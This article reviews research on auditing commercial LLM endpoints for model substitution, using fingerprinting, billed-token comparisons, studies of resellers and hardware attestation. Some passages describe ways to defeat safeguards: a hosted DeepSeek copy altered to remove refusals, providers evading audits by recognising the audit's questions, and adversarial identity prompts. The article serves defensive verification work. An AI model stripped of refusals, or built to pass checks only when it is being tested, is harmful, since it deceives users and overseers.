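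Using two probes with different sensitivities can help narrow down why an endpoint differs from the reference. If the endpoint passes KBF but its random sequences don't match the reference, it is most likely running the right model under different settings. If it fails KBF but gives the same unusual wrong answers to Stemma's questions as the claimed model, the provider may be serving a modified copy or another descendant of that model.

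## Audits of commercial endpoints

Researchers mostly test these methods on endpoints whose model they already know, but in a commercial audit only the provider knows which model is running. A mismatch could come from a substitution, an unusual setting or an error in the method, and the auditor needs further evidence to tell which.

### Ninety-six endpoints on OpenRouter

OpenRouter lets a caller choose which provider handles a request. On 2 October 2026, Parikh used this option to test 104 endpoints of 14 open-weight models, asking each endpoint his 96 one-word questions four times. The audit took 36,918 calls and cost $7.20. Four endpoints returned no data, and four others were advertised as serving a model that his 94 profiles did not cover, which left 96 endpoints of 13 models.

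For 92 of the 96, the profile that best explained the answers belonged to the advertised model. Parikh tested the other four again four days later, with and without a short system prompt of his own:

| Claimed model | Margin | Best match | Rank of claimed model in runs 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | −7.0 | Gemma 4 31B in every run | 91, 91, 91 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | −2.4 | Mistral Small 2603 in runs 1 and 3, Mixtral 8x22B in run 2 | 5, 3, 5 |
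| Kimi K2.5 | −0.9 | Kimi K2 in every run | 2, 2, 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.25 | Qwen 3.8 27B in run 1, Grok 4.5 in runs 2 and 3 | 4, 7, 9 |

Run 1 is the audit, run 2 repeats it without a system prompt, and run 3 repeats it with one. The ranks are out of 94 profiles. The margin, in nats per question, is the claimed model's score in run 1 minus the best score of any other model. The 92 matching endpoints had a median margin of +1.6.

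A margin of −7.0 means the answers to an average question were about 1,100 times as likely under the Gemma profile as under the Maverick one. A margin of −0.25 corresponds to a factor of 1.3. Over 96 questions even this adds up to 24 nats, which would be overwhelming evidence if the endpoint drew its answers in exactly the proportions stored in some profile. But providers of the same model differ too much for that assumption to hold. The three weakest matches, with margins between +0.12 and +0.24, were all other DeepSeek V4 Flash endpoints. Eleven of that model's 15 endpoints reasoned on nearly every call, three never did, and one did so on 38% of calls, so a single profile can't fit them all well.

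The profiles may have included answers from the suspect endpoints, because OpenRouter chose the providers when Parikh collected the answers. He estimated that such answers made up 0.5% of the Maverick profile and 17% of the Mistral Small 3.2 profile. When he replaced each profile with answers from the same model's other matching endpoints, all four mismatches remained, and 90 of the 91 matching endpoints he could recheck still matched.

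A match doesn't reveal whether a provider has quantized the model. Four Llama 3.3 70B endpoints that declare 8-bit precision had an average margin of about 3.5 nats, the same as the two that declare 16-bit precision.

Parikh also compared each endpoint with the pooled answers of the same model's other providers. This test flagged 22 endpoints, including the four mismatches. The other 18 still matched their advertised models, so most of the differences between providers were too small to suggest a different model. Two of the 18 were the remaining Llama 4 Maverick endpoints, probably flagged because their comparison pools included the suspect endpoint. When a model has few providers, one substituted endpoint can cause the test to flag the others.

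### Gemma 4 under the name Llama 4 Maverick

The fingerprint gave the first sign that the Maverick endpoint served another model, because 90 of the 94 profiles fit the endpoint's answers better than Maverick's own profile did. The result was the same in all three runs.

Parikh then sent the endpoint three messages, three times each: one asking for today's date, one for any instructions it had received before the message, and one for its name and the company that made it. In two of the three answers about its name, the model called itself Gemma 4, developed by Google DeepMind. All three answers about its instructions mentioned training by Google. Llama 4 Maverick endpoints from two other providers returned the names Llama and Meta every time.

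The bills provided a separate check. Providers charge by the token, and different tokenizers split the same message into different numbers of tokens:

| Message | Suspect endpoint | Gemma 4 31B | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's date | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Earlier instructions | 43 | 43 | 40 |
| Name and maker | 24 | 24 | 21 |

A fixed hidden prompt would add the same number of tokens to every message, but the token counts here differ from Maverick's by 5, 3 and 3. A second tokenizer would explain these differences. The counts identify the model as Gemma 4 but probably not its size, because the 26-billion-parameter version appears to use the same tokenizer. The evidence for the 31B version comes from the fingerprint method, which had profiles of both sizes.

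Any one of the three kinds of evidence could be misleading, but genuine Maverick weights seem unlikely to produce all three. Parikh concludes that the endpoint served Gemma 4. Why this happened is unknown, and a configuration error would produce the same evidence as a deliberate swap.

Parikh reported the finding to the provider and to OpenRouter on 14 October. The provider replied that the endpoint served Meta's official 8-bit release of Llama 4 Maverick, but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter found Parikh's requests in its own records and reproduced the counts the next day. By 20 October it no longer listed the endpoint.

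Customers could be affected without choosing this provider. On the day of the audit, Parikh sent ten requests for Llama 4 Maverick without naming a provider, and four of the responses had the suspect endpoint's token counts.

### One likely setting and two open cases

The Kimi K2.5 endpoint gave its one-word answers without reasoning, in a median of three tokens, while the other providers' endpoints reasoned on every call. K2.5 answers like the older Kimi K2 when reasoning is turned off, so we would expect this mismatch from the right model in that setting. Kimi K2 would give the same answers, so Parikh counts the case only as a likely difference in configuration.

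This endpoint also billed 19 more input tokens than its peers. The surplus fell to 1 when Parikh sent his own system prompt, so the provider had apparently added a default prompt that the caller's prompt replaced. The answers still matched Kimi K2 with his prompt in place, so the default prompt had not caused the match.

The DeepSeek V4 Flash endpoint is harder to interpret. The best match changed from Qwen to Grok between runs, so neither name is reliable. The billed token counts fitted DeepSeek's tokenizer plus a constant 79 extra tokens, and two other providers with the same surplus matched the claimed model. But the endpoint used 2,100 to 3,800 tokens of reasoning on simple questions about the date and its instructions, compared with 42 to 485 at one of those two providers. Its reasoning also contained the sentence "You are a large language model, trained by Google", although its replies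 named DeepSeek. Parikh thinks the evidence is against the endpoint serving the claimed weights but leaves the case unresolved. The model could have invented the sentence about Google, and the billed token counts favour DeepSeek.

Mistral's own endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2 gave answers closest to those of a later Mistral model in two of the three runs. Mistral might have been serving the newer release under the old name. It might instead have been serving the right weights with an added prompt, which would explain why the endpoint billed 12 more tokens than its peers on every message. Token counts can't show which release was served, because both use the same tokenizer.

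This case complicates verification because auditors usually treat the developer's own API as the trusted reference. An auditor who did so here could have rejected the three other providers of Mistral Small 3.2, which all matched the model they advertised.

### When providers of one model disagree

Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers serving the same models and found that ten pairs differed by more than his cut-off, the distance that 95% of pairs of different models exceed. He reports that these ten pairs differed more than two distinct models typically do, but this overstates the result, because a pair of providers can exceed the cut-off and still be more alike than most pairs of different models. For GPT-4, the distance between Microsoft's Azure service and OpenAI's own API was 0.392, while the median distance between different models was 0.463.

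One pair, Llama 3.2 3B at Cloudflare and at Parasail, stands out even by the stricter comparison, with a distance of 0.716. At least one of the two deployments must have differed considerably from an ordinary copy of the model, but the distance doesn't show which one or how. Bruckner lists updated weights, authorised quantization and caching as harmless explanations. He did not contact the providers before publishing, but he released the raw answers, with the time and provider of each request, so that others can check them.

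Bruckner's ten in 34 and Parikh's four in 96 are compatible because Bruckner counted large differences between providers, while Parikh counted endpoints that resembled some other model more than their own. Parikh's test for any difference between providers flagged 22 of 96 endpoints (23%), which is much closer to Bruckner's 29%.

### Palmyra X5 and Qwen

Both researchers also found that Writer's Palmyra X5 answers like Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 235B. Bruckner measured a distance of 0.141 between the two models, close to the median of 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers. In Parikh's data, Qwen3 235B scored 2.3 nats per question higher than the next candidate, a factor of about ten. The two studies used different questions and different scores, so the resemblance is unlikely to be an artifact of either method.

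Palmyra is also unusually close to Qwen. Deep Cogito trained Cogito v2.1 from a DeepSeek base, yet Bruckner found it 0.268 to 0.308 from its three nearest DeepSeek relatives, about twice as far as Palmyra is from Qwen.

Writer may have started from the Qwen weights and changed them little. It may instead have trained a different base model on Qwen's outputs, which could also explain the resemblance because Sun and colleagues found that shared training texts can make separate models alike. Overlapping training data might also contribute. One-word answers can't separate these explanations because they show only how a model behaves.

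A derived model can also lose the output patterns typical of its family, as Nvidia's Nemotron derivative of Llama 3.3 did, so a lack of resemblance does not rule out a shared origin.

Writer hasn't named a base model for Palmyra X5. It says the successor, Palmyra x6, is based on another company's model, GLM-5.2, which makes it more plausible that X5 also has an outside base but doesn't identify that base. Palmyra X5 bills 243 input tokens for a one-line question, while GPT-4o bills 12 for the same question, so added instructions may influence Palmyra's answers. Because Qwen3 235B has public weights, an investigator could use Stemma to look for its unusual mistakes and test whether Palmyra repeats them. Repeated mistakes would be better evidence of a shared origin, though Stemma also counts training on another model's outputs as descent. Confirming the base model would require access to Palmyra's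 weights or a statement from Writer.

### What billed tokens reveal

An auditor can look for hidden prompts by counting the tokens in a message with the model's official tokenizer and chat template (the standard text that surrounds each message), then comparing the total with the provider's count. If the provider's count is higher by the same amount for every message, that suggests the provider has added text.

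Wang and colleagues tried this on 75 open-weight endpoints at OpenRouter, as a supplement to AgentProv, and report that 44% deviated from the official template. That figure is not the share with hidden prompts, because it includes endpoints with too few tokens and endpoints whose counts varied between identical calls. Only nine endpoints had a constant surplus of tokens, and for five of those the surplus was a single token, too little for a substantive instruction.

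The largest surplus, 25 tokens on Llama 3.2 3B, may be harmless as well. Meta's template for recent Llama models inserts a short block with the knowledge cutoff and the date, and Wang and colleagues left it out of their reference count because providers may legitimately omit it. A provider that kept the block would appear to have added text. In Parikh's audit, three Llama 3.3 70B endpoints had the same 25-token surplus over their peers, and all three matched the advertised model.

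The scan matters for interpreting AgentProv's results because Wang and colleagues attribute its disagreements with text-based tests on five endpoints to hidden prompts. Three of the five endpoints had only one extra token. Hidden prompts are a possible explanation, since even one added space can disrupt those tests, but one extra token is weak evidence of a hidden prompt.

Parikh compared each endpoint's bills with those of other providers of the same model, which use the same tokenizer. Nineteen of 95 endpoints billed more than their peers. These included all four endpoints that did not match their claimed model, but also 15 that did. A higher bill therefore justifies a closer look but does not by itself indicate substitution.

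Some developers' own models come with far more added text. A request for today's date was billed as 1,247 input tokens on Grok 4.7, and every message was billed as 1,235 more tokens than on GPT-4o. GPT-5.5 and three other OpenAI models gave the correct date even though only 11 tokens were billed for the question, so they must have received the date in some way that the bill didn't record. Parikh sent all these requests through OpenRouter, so he couldn't tell whether OpenRouter or the developer had added the information.

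### Why token counts can't establish a family

*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* reports a test of whether token counts can also show that two models belong to the same family. The researcher, Bo Chen, sent 30 varied texts to both models in a pair and subtracted one model's count from the other's for each text. The score was the share of texts with the most common difference. If $d_i$ is the difference for text $i$, $m$ the most common difference and $n$ the number of texts, then

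$$s = \frac{\text{number of texts with } d_i = m}{n}$$

Subtracting the counts accounts for a hidden prompt of fixed length. In the Maverick case, the suspect endpoint's counts differ from Gemma 4's by 0, 0 and 0, which gives a score of 1. They differ from Maverick's by 5, 3 and 3, which gives 0.67.

On the first 12 pairs, a threshold of 0.725 separated models of the same family from unrelated ones without error. Chen then tried the same threshold on 12 new pairs, but rate limits, blocked routes and missing token counts left only six usable. The test correctly classified both unrelated pairs but only two of the four same-family pairs. It missed a pair of Qwen 3.8 versions, which scored 0.54, and a pair of DeepSeek V4 versions, which scored 0.43.

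Six pairs are too few to estimate an error rate reliably, but the two misses show that models sold under one family name can produce different token counts. This doesn't undermine Parikh's conclusion, because he used the counts to check for a particular tokenizer rather than a family, and their exact agreement with Gemma 4's is good evidence of that tokenizer. However, a dishonest reseller can alter the counts it reports, so correct counts are weaker evidence of honesty than incorrect counts are of a problem.

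### A model's own name

A model can also give the wrong name even when the provider hasn't substituted another model. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used prompts designed to get past models' training about their identity. Among the 2024 models they tested, Llama 3.1 70B named OpenAI as its developer, and Alibaba's Qwen-Max named Anthropic. They treat such answers as signs that a model was trained on other models' outputs, but ordinary web text about chatbots could have a similar effect. Because the prompts were adversarial, the results don't show how often models answer a plain question about their identity incorrectly.

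The answer "Gemma" was stronger evidence in the Maverick case because other endpoints running Maverick gave the right name when asked the same question, and because the fingerprint had pointed to Gemma before Parikh asked. A correct name would have been less informative, since a provider can put one in the system prompt.

### The unofficial resellers

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang and colleagues studied 17 resellers that offer closed models in places where the developers don't sell them, or at lower prices. Individuals whose identity was unclear ran 15 of these services, and four have since shut down. Between September and December 2025, they audited three of the most popular services, testing eight OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models at each, for a total of 24 endpoints.

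LLMmap, which the researchers had extended with newer models, matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%) to a model other than the advertised one. The mismatches differ in seriousness:

- Four matched a model from another company. Two GPT-5 endpoints matched the small open model GLM-4 9B, a GPT-4o mini endpoint matched Qwen2.5 7B, and a DeepSeek endpoint matched Gemma 2 9B.
- Two endpoints for DeepSeek's reasoning model matched its version without reasoning.
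- Five matched another model from the same developer. In two of these cases it was a larger and more expensive model, which a reseller would have no financial reason to supply.

LLMmap could recognize the eight models, since it identified them correctly through the developers' own APIs. In another test, on six endpoints with known models, it had a 3% rate of wrongly flagging endpoints that served the claimed model and a 5% rate of missing substitutes. Those endpoints were probably simpler than those of real resellers, who may add prompts or change settings. When Fang and colleagues varied such conditions, LLMmap rejected 19 of 30 genuine models.

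LLMmap's identification of two endpoints sold as GPT-5 as GLM-4 9B is particularly doubtful. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, the two endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. A model with nine billion parameters could hardly have come so close, since Qwen2.5 7B, a model of similar size, solved 3% of the same problems. LLMmap may have picked the wrong model, or the resellers may have sent different requests to different models. Either seems more likely than the explanation Zhang and colleagues suggest, that a substitute can score nearly as well as the claimed model on standard tests. The endpoints were probably unusual in some way, but the evidence doesn't establish that they served GLM-4 9B.

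A correct match did not guarantee quality either. LLMmap recognised Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 84% through Google's API. The researchers guess that the resellers had reduced or disabled the model's reasoning. A paper that relied on such an endpoint would have misleading results even though it named the right model. Paying more would not have protected against this, since an endpoint's price had no clear relationship to its loss of accuracy.

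Zhang and colleagues recommend avoiding an endpoint if it fails any of four checks: the LLMmap fingerprint, Model Equality Testing, stability of accuracy and response time, and the operator's legal registration. This is a reasonable rule for a researcher who needs reproducible results and can use another endpoint. It would be a poor basis for accusing a reseller of fraud, because an added prompt can make an endpoint fail the equality test even when it serves the advertised model.

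The 46% can't be compared directly with the 4% in Parikh's audit. Parikh tested open-weight models, which any company can host, on OpenRouter, which discloses its providers. Zhang and colleagues tested mostly closed models, along with two from DeepSeek, at resellers that hide their sources. The closed models on OpenRouter appear genuine so far. Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenAI models there with the same models on OpenAI's own API, and AgentProv found no significant difference for any of them.

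### Announced changes and a break-in

A mismatch can also result from a change the provider has announced. According to The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026), DeepSeek arranged to answer all requests for V4 Pro from 14 September 2026 with V4.1 Flash, at Flash's lower price. An auditor who used DeepSeek's API as the reference after that date would collect answers from the wrong model and could reject an honest provider that still served V4 Pro.

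A provider may switch models only for certain requests. 商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes how Anthropic passes requests for Claude Fable 5 to the less capable Opus 4.8 when a filter detects sensitive content. Anthropic notifies the user, and the response data name the model that answered. An audit using only harmless questions wouldn't trigger this switch.

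In November 2026, the company Prime Intellect unknowingly served a modified version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an intruder had replaced the hosted model with a copy altered to remove its refusals. The copy refused almost nothing on safety tests but scored the same as the original on two capability tests.

The tokenizer and chat template also stayed the same, so token counts would not have revealed the swap. Methods that tolerate small modifications might have missed it too, since LLMmap generally identified such edited copies as the original in the FLIPS study. FLIPS labels edited copies separately, so it would have had a better chance of detecting the swap, as would regularly checking whether the model still refused harmful requests.

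### Proof from the hardware

A provider who knows an audit's questions can defeat it by handling those questions differently from ordinary requests. New and private questions make this harder. Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to imitate the tool choices of a larger one. The small model passed AgentProv on the situations it had trained on and failed on new ones, but this was only one pair of models. Parikh hasn't tested his own method against a provider that tries to evade it.

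According to Bruckner's summary of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), simply comparing outputs fails because endpoints serving the advertised model also vary in what they return. The paper proposes a stronger guarantee, hardware attestation, in which the processor certifies what it is running.

The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that the provider's other software can't alter. The processor computes a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the weights or software changes, and signs it with a key built into the chip. The customer checks the signature against the chip maker's public key and compares the hash with one published by the model's developer. This would detect a swap like the one at Prime Intellect if someone checked the hash during those 53 hours.

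Attestation moves most of the work from the customer to the provider, who must buy suitable hardware, set up the protected environment and accept any loss of speed. The developer must publish a hash for every official release, including quantized ones, and approve new hashes when the serving software changes. The customer must still trust the chip maker. If a request passes through a reseller, the signature must also cover the particular reply. Otherwise, the reseller could show a valid certificate from one machine and send an answer from another.

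Proof of what an endpoint runs has to cover more than the weights, because a hidden prompt or a missing reasoning step can change the answers without altering the model. 商傳媒 reports proposals to attach a signed statement to every reply, listing the model's name, a hash of its weights, its numerical precision and a hash of the system prompt. A customer could then detect a changed prompt without reading it. But a reseller that profits from substituting another model has no reason to offer this proof unless its customers or the model's developers demand it.
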